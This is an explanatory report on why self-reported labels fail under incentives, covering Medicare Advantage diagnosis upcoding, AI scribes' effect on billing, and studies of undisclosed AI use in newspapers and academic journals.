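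The American cost-of-living index is a better counterexample, because governments did use it to make decisions, yet Campbell thought it relatively immune to distortion. A likely reason is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a government agency, gathers the data itself, so people who would benefit from a higher figure don't report it themselves.

New York schools used to mark their own pupils' high-school exit exams. On the history exam, pupils were 14 times as likely to score 65, the pass mark, as 64, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs. An inflated score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses.

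The Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* recounts that the state then stopped schools from marking the exams, and the tampering appeared to end soon afterwards. Pupils still had to pass, so high stakes alone had not been enough to corrupt the scores. The teachers also seem to have tampered out of custom, to spare pupils a retake or a lesser diploma. People may therefore falsify a record out of kindness, even when they have little to gain themselves.

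Low-cost checks can work as well as independent measurement. Chilean food companies print their own nutrition tables, but anyone can buy the product and test it. Jacob and Levitt thought Chicago could greatly reduce answer-changing at fairly low cost by adopting safeguards like those used for American university entrance exams.

Many people also stay honest under pressure. Two-thirds of ambulance trusts showed no sign of having "corrected" their times. St George's, a London hospital trust, drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended it before the government withdrew the trust's status as a transplant centre. Bevan and Hood worry that such honesty may not last, because honest organisations see others rewarded for cheating and learn to cheat too.

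### When is an AI label likely to fail?

Someone facing an unwelcome AI label can accept it, hide the AI use, redescribe the work or make the work differently. A person who cares only about money will choose the cheapest option. In the earlier example, labelling cost the creator 20, and hiding the AI use cost 15 on average, given a 30% chance of discovery. Suppose that calling the work "AI-assisted" costs 3, because a few clients ask awkward questions, and that making it by hand costs an extra 12.

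The creator will then call it "AI-assisted". If a stricter definition rules that out, working by hand becomes the cheapest option, as reformulation was for yogurt makers. But if handwork costs an extra 40, the creator will hide the AI use instead. Honest labelling becomes the cheapest choice only if hiding gets riskier, for example if the chance of discovery rises to 60%, which raises the average cost of hiding to 30.

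An AI label is therefore more likely to fail the more of these conditions hold:

- A lot depends on the label, such as sales, a job or a legal duty.
- The person who gains or loses from the label also applies it, or someone sympathetic to them does.
- Nobody can cheaply check the label against the work or the way it was made.
- The definition is loose enough for people to move the same work into a better category.
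- Changing how the work is made costs more than changing what the label says.
- Whoever enforces the label would rather not find errors.

The last condition comes from the English hospitals. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in which nobody systematically checked the data behind the star ratings, and ministers who wanted to announce shorter waits had little reason to check them. A platform that earns more when AI content goes unlabelled similarly has little reason to look for missing labels.

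People may forget a label when nothing depends on it, but they have no reason to game it. When the stakes are high, self-reporting is particularly risky if the reports are hard to check. Fixing either problem can be enough. New York took marking away from schools, while Chile let food companies keep reporting on their own products, which anyone could test.

A freelance writer's statement that an article is "100% human" meets most of the conditions. The writer may lose clients by admitting to AI use, makes the statement personally, and leaves no reliable trace of how the article was written. A watermark on a picture is more promising, as long as it survives, because the person posting the picture does not apply it. A bank's claim that a loan officer made a decision is harder to trust, because the bank also holds the records.

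The incentives also suggest which errors to expect. In Chicago, cheating rose most in the classes with the most to lose, so people who face a large label penalty, such as poets and influencers, should be the most likely to conceal AI use. Where omitting a label is riskier than adding a needless one, as with allergen warnings, people are more likely to label too much than too little.

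## What does diagnosis upcoding show about labels that carry money?

Private health insurers in the United States can earn more by recording more illnesses for the same patient. Each diagnosis code is in effect a label with a payment attached, and researchers have spent decades studying how hospitals and insurers respond to that incentive. Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than the patient's condition warrants, because payment depends on the code.

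### From a code to a payment

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. Medicare Advantage covered 55% of eligible people in 2025 and will cost about $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

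If every member brought in the same amount, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore pays more for people it expects to need more care, a method known as risk adjustment. It has five steps:

1. A doctor or hospital records a diagnosis after seeing the patient in person or by video. The medical record must contain evidence for it.
2. The insurer sends the code to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.
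3. CMS puts the code into a group of conditions that cost a similar amount to treat. If a patient has codes for several stages of the same disease, only the most severe counts.
4. CMS adds the value of each group to a value for the patient's age, sex and circumstances. The total is the risk score, and the average patient in traditional Medicare scores 1.0.
5. CMS multiplies the insurer's base rate by the risk score to get the next year's payment.

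In an example from MedPAC's 2026 report, using 2022 prices, an insurer receives $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man who has diabetes without complications. Of that, $6,726 is for his age and sex and $1,284 is for the diabetes. If the insurer also reports a code for vascular disease, it receives another $3,620, or 45% more, whether or not he gets any treatment for the condition. Across the 20 most common condition groups, each addition is worth about $3,400 a year on average.

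Insurers that code cautiously can also lose customers. MedPAC compares two imaginary insurers with the same patients and costs. One codes more heavily and has a risk score of 1.03, while the other has 0.97. The heavier coder gets $52 per member per month to spend on extra benefits, and the other gets $15. Even with the top quality rating, the insurer that codes less would get only $49.

### Sicker patients or heavier coding?

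An insurer with high risk scores may simply have sicker members. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) avoids this problem by studying a 1988 reform that suddenly changed the prices hospitals received for 43% of Medicare admissions. Since 1984, Medicare had paid hospitals a fixed price per stay based on the patient's diagnosis group.

Hospitals responded to the new price list mainly by recording patients under the codes whose prices had risen most, though patients had no reason to become sicker to match. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, and they didn't treat those patients more intensively or provide better care.

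*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) examines how the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in an area changed as more of them joined private Medicare plans. Suppose half of a county's Medicare members have an average score of 0.9 and the other half average 1.1, and the healthier half moves to private plans. If private insurers code the same way, the county's average stays at 1.0, because switching insurers doesn't change anyone's health. If their coding raises scores by 10%, the healthier half's average rises to 0.99 and the county's to 1.045. A rise in the overall average therefore points to heavier coding, even if private plans attract unusually healthy or unusually sick people.

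Average risk scores rose as private plans gained members. Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The insurers most closely integrated with their doctors had the highest scores, according to UT Austin (2015). More recently, Meyers and colleagues, whose work MedPAC summarises, found that after a doctor joined a corporate primary care practice, the risk scores of the doctor's private-plan patients rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients didn't use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise.

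None of these figures is an estimate of fraud. Part of the gap comes from private insurers recording real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, because those doctors mostly earn nothing by listing every condition. MedPAC calls the whole gap "coding intensity" and says it can't separate fraud from thoroughness in the data.

Kronick and colleagues found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Oseran and colleagues used laboratory data and medical records to compare people in the two systems, and found that diabetes was more common in private plans but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. The gap in reported obesity and kidney disease therefore seems to come from differences in coding rather than health. The comparison doesn't establish whether private insurers recorded too much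 or doctors in traditional Medicare recorded too little.

### How much does it cost?

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay private insurers $76 billion (14%) more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of that, about $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, meaning private plans attract people who need less care than their risk scores predict. Coding accounts for $22 billion, and other differences reduce the total by about $3 billion.

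MedPAC projects that heavier coding will make the risk scores of people in private plans about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A standard 5.9% cut still leaves the scores about 4% too high. MedPAC puts the total cost of heavier coding at $233 billion over the 20 years to 2026.

"Similar" here means matched on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the insurance programme for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution or the community. If private plans have members who are sicker in other ways, as the diabetes finding suggests they may, MedPAC will attribute some real illness to coding. But three recent studies using other methods or data all produced slightly higher estimates than MedPAC's.

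Insurers reject MedPAC's figures, and CMS leaders published different estimates of coding earlier in 2026, according to Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS concluded that the 5.9% cut was sufficient, but MedPAC thinks a 9.3% cut would be needed to remove the effect of coding in 2026.

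### Overpayment without false codes

Some codes are false. The Villages Health, a Florida medical group, agreed to a $542 million settlement over what the Department of Justice called fake diagnosis codes submitted from 2020 to 2024, as Pifer Parduhn reported in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (2026). The health department's inspector general has audited high-risk diagnoses in at least 30 insurance contracts and found that medical records did not support 70% of the codes it checked. Codes for acute stroke were wrong 96% of the time. Most of those patients should have had the code for a past stroke, which brings no extra payment. The auditors chose codes they suspected were wrong, so the error rate for all codes is probably much lower.

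Other codes are defensible but selective. In chart reviews, insurers pay staff to search old medical records for diagnoses that the doctor never put on a claim. Insurers also arrange health risk assessments, often at the member's home, which sometimes rely on what members say about their own health. In 2022, chart reviews were the only source for 9 million reported conditions, and assessments were the only source for 5.7 million. No other record from that year showed a doctor or hospital treating the member for the condition.

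These two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for roughly half of all coding intensity. Many of the diagnoses may be correct. For example, a patient can have mild kidney disease that needs no treatment this year, but Medicare pays the insurer as though the patient will need a typical amount of care for it.

An insurer can also profit by looking for only one kind of mistake. Suppose its files omit ten real conditions and include ten that the patients don't have. If each condition adds $3,400 a year to what the insurer is paid, the errors cancel out. If reviewers search only for omissions, the insurer gains $34,000 a year, even though every code they add is correct. Several lawsuits accuse insurers of searching this way.

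Insurers must withdraw codes they know to be wrong. Independence Blue Cross, a Philadelphia insurer, agreed to pay $22.5 million over allegations that it had failed to do so, according to Gleeson's *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M* (2026). The AIDS Healthcare Foundation agreed to pay $1.44 million over codes it had allegedly submitted or failed to delete, according to the Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026). But it is difficult to prove that an insurer knew about an error if it deliberately avoided checking for errors.

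Medicare can overpay an insurer even when every code in the insurer's files is correct, because it bases its prices on the incomplete records of traditional Medicare. Suppose 100 patients cost $6,000 each, and the 20 who have a certain condition cost another $3,000 each, for a total of $660,000. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the condition in only 10 of the 20.

The ten recorded patients cost $9,000 each. The other 90 cost $6,333 on average, because ten of them have the condition but no record of it. Medicare therefore pays $6,333 for each patient and an extra $2,667 for each recorded case. A private insurer that correctly records all 20 cases receives about $686,700, or 4% more than the care costs. An auditor comparing the codes with the medical records would find nothing wrong.

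Nobody knows how much of the real $22 billion arises this way, but most of it could, without anyone telling a provable lie.

### What have the countermeasures achieved?

Since 2010, Medicare has cut all private plans' risk scores by the same percentage, at first 3.41% and since 2018 about 5.9%. The cut is cheap to administer and requires no proof about any patient. In 2026 it will remove roughly three-fifths of the effect of heavier coding. But because the cut is the same however an insurer behaves, adding a code still brings in about 94% of its usual value. The cut also penalises insurers that code lightly. In 2024, 16% of members were in organisations that coded too lightly to make up for it, while eight organisations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare levels.

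Geruso argued in 2015 that Medicare should give less weight to the conditions that insurers can most easily manipulate. Medicare's V28 payment formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, does much of this. Under V28, Medicare no longer pays insurers extra for angina, a type of chest pain that the heaviest-coding plans had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so insurers gain nothing by choosing the more severe code.

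This has worked better than anything else so far. In 2024, private plans' scores were about 18% above traditional levels under the old formula, but would have been about 9% above them if V28 had fully applied. The heaviest coders lost the most, although the effect was uneven. Three organisations that were all close to 15% under the old formula were at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under the new one.

The improvement may fade as insurers learn which codes now pay. When Medicare dropped a different set of codes starting in 2014, coding intensity grew faster for a time. MedPAC has only one year of actual data on V28. Dropping a code also gives insurers more reason to avoid patients who really have the condition, because insurers no longer receive anything extra for them.

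From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer hasn't linked to a particular appointment or hospital stay, except for members who have switched insurers. It expects to save $6.84 billion that year, nearly all of it from this rule. CMS looked at 88.8 million such records from 2023 and couldn't match about 85% of them to any visit. One organisation warned CMS that insurers could link the records to visits afterwards. Diagnoses found only in health risk assessments will still count.

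CMS can check codes against medical records and demand repayment, but it has recovered very little. Audits of 37 contracts for 2007 brought in $13.7 million, and CMS audited nothing for the next three years. Until recently, it recovered money only for the patients it had checked, usually 201 per contract. If an insurer with 50,000 members had overcharged by $1,000 each, it would have repaid about $200,000 and kept nearly $50 million.

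A 2023 rule would have let CMS apply the error rate in a sample to a much larger group of members. The insurer Humana sued, and a federal court struck down the rule in September 2025 because of flaws in how CMS had adopted it. CMS has appealed. It has also promised to audit every contract, and selected 355 contracts for its audits of 2019 payments. But even a perfect audit would catch only codes that the medical record doesn't support, so it would miss most selective coding.

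The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money it recovers. These suits help against upcoding because employees may know what the insurer knew, which medical records rarely show. The suits can also target individuals. In 2024, an insurer in western New York and the head of its analytics company agreed to pay a combined total of up to $100 million to settle allegations that medical conditions were exaggerated or didn't exist, according to ABC News' *In Settling Fraud Case, N.Y. Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* (2024).

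The government can also bring cases under the Act without a whistleblower. Two smaller settlements came in August 2026. Complete Health, a primary care company, agreed to pay $14 million (Pifer Parduhn, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*, 2026), and Monogram Health, a Medicare Advantage provider, agreed to pay $2.4 million (Department of Justice, *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M*, 2026).

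These and the cases against The Villages Health, Independence Blue Cross and the AIDS Healthcare Foundation total about $582 million. That is less than 3% of what MedPAC estimates heavier coding will cost in 2026 alone, and some of the cases cover several years. The threat of a suit may deter other false coding, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

### Do AI note-taking tools increase coding?

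Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. According to HLTH (2026), one company advertises that its scribe recovers about $13,000 a year in revenue per clinician.

The measured gains are smaller. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, using visits from January 2023 to April 2025. The adopters' billing rose 5.8% in the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work, and insurers didn't refuse more of their claims, UCSF reports. The increase was worth about $3,044 per doctor a year. Some of it came from extra visits, because adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, according to TechTarget. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers couldn't say whether the rest reflected more services, better records or exaggeration.

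At Riverside Health in Virginia, clinicians who used an AI scribe recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit that affect risk scores, according to Digital Health Insights. If that happened across private Medicare plans, Medicare would pay insurers more, though the increase would be less than 14% because many of the extra codes would repeat conditions already on file.

The data company Trilliant Health examined bills from six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes and found a shift towards more expensive visit codes in all of them. But its data run from 2018 to 2024, and many doctors started using these tools only towards the end of that period, so something else probably caused part of the shift. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Trilliant's researcher, Oakes, suspects that doctors used to bill for less work than they did. In its *Fact Sheet*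 (2026), the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, dismisses claims that AI has increased coding intensity as unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population.

More complete notes aren't always more accurate. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that doctors approved and found that doctors added words of doubt more often than they removed them, according to HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026). Insurers can't claim for a diagnosis from an ordinary appointment if it is recorded only as "probable". If the draft leaves out that word and a busy doctor doesn't put it back, Medicare pays for a condition the doctor only suspected.

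It could also make audits less useful. GAO, the US government's auditor, found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy and noted that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts. Without them, an auditor would be checking a code against a note drafted by the same software that suggested the code.

### How do diagnosis codes compare with AI labels?

Diagnosis codes and AI labels are both reported by someone with a stake in the answer, have categories with vague boundaries, and are expensive to check. A writer who calls a largely generated article "AI-assisted" exploits the same kind of vagueness as an insurer that picks the more severe of two plausible codes. But the insurer gains by overstating severity, whereas the writer usually gains by understating AI involvement.

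| | Diagnosis code | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding one | The insurer earns about $3,400 a year for a common condition | The creator usually loses trust, attention or sales |
| Evidence left behind | Medical records, prescriptions and laboratory tests | Often only the finished work |
| Most likely error | Too many labels | Too few labels |

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn nothing extra for recording a diagnosis, so they leave many off their claims, even though they have no particular reason to hide them. People who lose money by adding an AI label will probably omit it even more often, except when AI is a selling point, as it can be for a company seeking investors.

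Missing labels are also harder to find than false ones. An auditor looking for upcoding starts with the codes an insurer submitted and asks for the records behind them. An auditor looking for hidden AI use has to search everything without a label. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 30% coverage, that means searching 903 unlabelled items to find the 210 that AI made, often with no record of how they were made.

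Researchers could estimate insurers' overcoding without checking each diagnosis, because they could compare the insurers' patients with millions of similar patients in traditional Medicare, where codes affected payments much less. AI labels rarely have such a comparison group. If a newspaper declares AI use in 2% of its articles, the declarations alone can't show whether it hardly uses AI or is hiding a lot of its use.

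## Do writers and publishers declare the AI they use?

Researchers measure undeclared AI use by estimating total use from the text and then looking for disclosures. Detection methods flag some human work as AI and miss some AI work, and researchers can overlook a disclosure that an author put in an unexpected place.

### How do researchers estimate undeclared use?

The most direct way to check for undeclared AI use is to run each text through an AI detector. Commercial detectors such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI are trained on large collections of human and AI writing, then score a new text for its resemblance to each. The result applies to a particular article, so an editor can act on it.

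The other method is to count words, because language models use some words far more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the abstracts that people write alone and 11% of those they write with AI. If it now appears in 3% of all abstracts, people probably used AI to write about 20% of them, since that mix would produce the 3%. Real studies do this with many words at once. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. Another group found signs of AI in at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*. These estimates apply only to groups of papers. Word counts can't identify an author who hid AI use, because people also use these words when they write without AI.

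The arithmetic is the same for both methods. If a share *e* of human texts and a share *s* of AI-assisted texts trigger a flag, and *q* is the share of all texts with a flag, then the share of AI-assisted texts is

(*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In the example, that is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. For a detector, *e* is the false positive rate and *s* is the share of AI texts it flags.

Researchers can measure the detector's false positive rate, *e*, quite well, because hardly anyone used AI to write papers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted to the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) before then. The detector flagged 40 of them, or 0.22%, compared with 23% of the abstracts from 2024, so false positives probably account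 for only about one in a hundred of the 2024 flags.

The share of AI texts that a detector catches is harder to measure, because nobody knows which recent texts involved AI, but papers with AI disclosures provide some evidence. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran Originality.AI on 7,251 articles published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open from January 2022 to March 2025. Fifteen articles included a disclosure that AI had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged only six of them. It is meant to flag articles that are more than 10% AI-generated, so it may have been correct not to flag some that AI had only polished.

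In March 2025, the detector flagged 11.3% of the journal's articles. If it catches 40% of AI-assisted articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share of AI-assisted articles was about 26%. But the 40% figure comes from only six out of 15 cases. The detector could plausibly catch between 16% and 68% of AI-assisted articles, which would put the true share between about 15% and two-thirds.

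Neither method can reliably distinguish text that a person wrote and AI polished from text that AI wrote, though many rules treat the two differently.

### Newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, classifying 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

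Pangram's staff helped to write this study, and the company's owners benefit from evidence that undeclared AI is common. Two of the authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the technical report on the detector, and Spero is the company's chief executive. The 0.001% false positive rate that the study cites for news comes from a post by Emi on Pangram's blog.

Still, the 9% estimate doesn't depend on that figure. Evanko and Di Natale, who work for the AACR, used the same detector and got a false positive rate about 200 times higher, though on scientific abstracts. Even at their rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about 400 of the roughly 17,000 newspaper articles it flagged.

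Russell and colleagues also ran GPTZero, a competing detector, on 1,000 of the articles. Its results matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" verdicts and 78.4% of its "AI-generated" ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of it, close to Pangram's total, although the detectors' results would differ on many individual articles.

To count disclosures, the researchers read 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, each from a different newspaper. Only five mentioned AI, all of them environmental reports such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts.

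Of the 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI, so most of the undisclosed use in this sample broke no published rule, although it left readers just as uninformed. The *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily* banned AI. The other seven allowed it if the journalist disclosed it, and all five disclosures came from those seven.

Seven newspapers are too few to show that disclosure rules work. With a sample that small, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. Weather reports are also an easy case for disclosure. Oregon Live, for example, ends its AI-drafted forecasts with a sentence saying that AI wrote the draft from National Weather Service information. A newsroom that automates its forecasts can add such a sentence automatically, but a reporter who uses a chatbot for a story about the city council has to choose to disclose it.

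Few reporters seem to declare the AI they use. Russell and colleagues followed ten reporters who had at least three articles in the main collection flagged by Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT, but 40% of their articles from 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The researchers chose them for their flagged articles, so they don't represent reporters in general.

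A newspaper may not know that a piece it publishes was written with AI. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, but 0.7% of other articles. Guests such as politicians and executives wrote many of the flagged pieces, while some veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces. Editors can't disclose a guest's use of AI to readers unless they ask about it. The same problem affects quotations. One article in the *Calexico Chronicle* appeared to be human-written but contained a quotation that Pangram flagged, probably because the source had used AI to write it.

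Readers have a practical reason to want to know whether AI wrote an article. In the 2026 version of Russell and colleagues' study, AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims.

### Academic journals

Most leading journals require authors to disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in PNAS, examined the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 didn't mention AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

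He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Their word-based method suggested that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

Journal policies seem to have made little difference. AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so the share is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect. This is only a rough test, because He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some of the papers may be older than the rule.

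The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements. Some journals ask authors to put them in the cover letter, on the submission form or just before the references. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports a disclosure in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%, which is still low but 25 times He and Bu's figure.

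He and Bu acknowledge that the method behind the 40-to-1 ratio can mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI writing. It also can't distinguish AI use that must be disclosed from use that needn't be, such as grammar checks at some journals. The ratio may exaggerate how many authors failed to disclose AI use, because some could have done so where He and Bu didn't look.

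When submission forms ask about AI use, disclosures can be counted without searching the papers for them. The BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, has required authors to answer such a question since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals by that November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. The monthly rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

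The American JAMA Network introduced similar questions in 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted up to May 2025. MedPage Today reports that the figure was 3.3% when the researchers extended the count to October and more than 105,000 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over the whole period. Perlis thinks AI use is "absolutely underreported".

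Surveys also suggest that authors underreport their AI use. Between 28% and 76% of researchers say they use AI, according to EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026). But a researcher who has used ChatGPT for one project may not have used it for the manuscript they submitted, so the surveys don't show how many authors failed to declare AI use.

The AACR's figures are a better guide because both cover the same journals. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of abstracts submitted to these journals, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions. If every flag was right and every submission with a disclosure was flagged, authors disclosed AI use in 25% of flagged submissions. The share of all AI-assisted submissions with a disclosure would be lower if the detector missed some AI use. The AACR requires disclosure, yet fewer than a quarter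 of authors who used AI complied, according to *Nature*, as cited in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

Readers may never see what authors truthfully disclose on a submission form. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to JAMA Network Open, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 0.2% of its published articles. Part of this gap arises because their study period began before the journal asked about AI, and they counted only AI used for writing. Even if all 15 disclosures they found appeared after the journal began asking, the published rate would be about 0.4%. Writing and editing account for a little over half of the declared uses across the JAMA Network, so the comparable rate for submissions is about 2.4%, six times the published rate.

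Some of the remaining gap may arise because manuscripts with a declaration were more likely to be rejected or withdrawn before review. Some authors may also have told the editors they used AI without mentioning it in the article.

### Does asking directly help?

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference.

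| Venue | What it asked of authors | What researchers counted | Share disclosing AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked journals, since 2023 | Usually a statement in the paper, where there was a rule | Methods and acknowledgements of published papers | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| JAMA Network, 2023–25 | An answer to a compulsory question | Answers for submitted manuscripts | 3.3% | MedPage Today |
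| BMJ Group, 2024 | An answer to a compulsory question, with a description of the use | Answers for submitted manuscripts | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025 | Disclosure in the text or on a checklist | Accepted papers and their checklists | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| ICLR 2026 | Disclosure in a separate section of the paper | Submitted papers | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

The BMJ Group and the JAMA Network also asked directly about AI use, so asking directly can't explain why the conferences did so much better. It may explain part of the gap between those two publishers and He and Bu's 0.1%, but the researchers also looked in different places.

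Computer scientists may use AI more, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in disclosure rates between ICLR and the BMJ journals. If authors at both were equally willing to disclose AI use, it would have to be 11 times as common at ICLR, which is possible only if fewer than 9% of the BMJ manuscripts involved AI. That figure seems too low, because the AACR's detector flagged 23% of abstracts in the same year and surveys give even higher figures.

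ICLR authors must therefore have been more likely to disclose their AI use. If 23% of the BMJ manuscripts involved AI, about a quarter of the authors who used it disclosed it. At ICLR, the share was at least 64%, even if every author used AI, which is at least two and a half times the BMJ share.

Their reasons are less clear. ICLR's submissions came about a year after the BMJ manuscripts, when AI use was more familiar. Machine learning researchers may also be less ashamed of using the tools that their field builds. The rules also differed. Mohapatra and Pruthi write that ICLR "encouraged" a disclosure section, but in ICLR (2025), a blog post about AI-written papers and reviews, the organisers told authors and reviewers that they must disclose AI use. They also said they would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use, meaning they would reject them on their own authority. Authors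 had already submitted by then, but the announcement enforced a policy that ICLR had published earlier, so fear of rejection may have contributed to the 64%.

All these things changed at once, so the figures can't show how much each one mattered. A publisher could find out by giving a random half of its authors one version of its form and the rest another, but none of these studies did so.

### What do the disclosures reveal?

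Most AI disclosures at ICLR contain little that a reader couldn't have guessed. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the disclosures they examined mentioned using AI to edit the paper, while only 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, 2.1% generating synthetic data and 1.6% translation. The pattern was similar at EMNLP, where 81.4% mentioned editing and 2.5% synthetic data.

Writers tend to declare almost the reverse of what researchers want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose each of 21 uses of AI, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54. Editing for readability was among the five lowest-rated uses.

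Authors may not be hiding the weightier uses, since few papers need synthetic data and many need editing, but the disclosures can't show whether they are. If a researcher used AI to propose a hypothesis but mentions only the editing, the statement is true but incomplete, and a text detector wouldn't reveal the omission.

Some disclosures may have no connection to the paper they appear in. The same three paragraphs appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. They state that a language model helped polish the text but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that the authors take full responsibility. This is one of the more complete disclosures in the collection. Shared authorship doesn't explain the repetition, and the AI detector Pangram flagged the paragraphs as AI-generated.

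The statement may well be accurate for many of those 95 papers, less than 1% of the ICLR papers with a disclosure. But a reader can't tell which authors checked it against what they had done and which were over-labelling, pasting it in to satisfy the rule. For 2027, ICLR has made the section compulsory and put sample wording in its paper template. These changes may produce fuller statements, but they also make pasting easier.

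Disclosures in medicine also often lack detail. At the BMJ journals, 87% of authors who declared AI use said it had improved their writing, and 31% didn't name the tool. The journal Eurosurveillance requires authors to give the tool's version. In *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors and Reviewers*, Sarachaga and Steffens found that 70 of 961 authors declared AI use, but only 13 gave the version. Journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* complained that authors often left out basic details or put them in the wrong place.

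### Are authors afraid or confused?

Times Higher Education reported He and Bu's 0.1% disclosure rate under the headline *Fear of stigma blamed*. But He and Bu studied papers and did not ask authors for their reasons, and they also suggested confusion about the rules as a possible cause.

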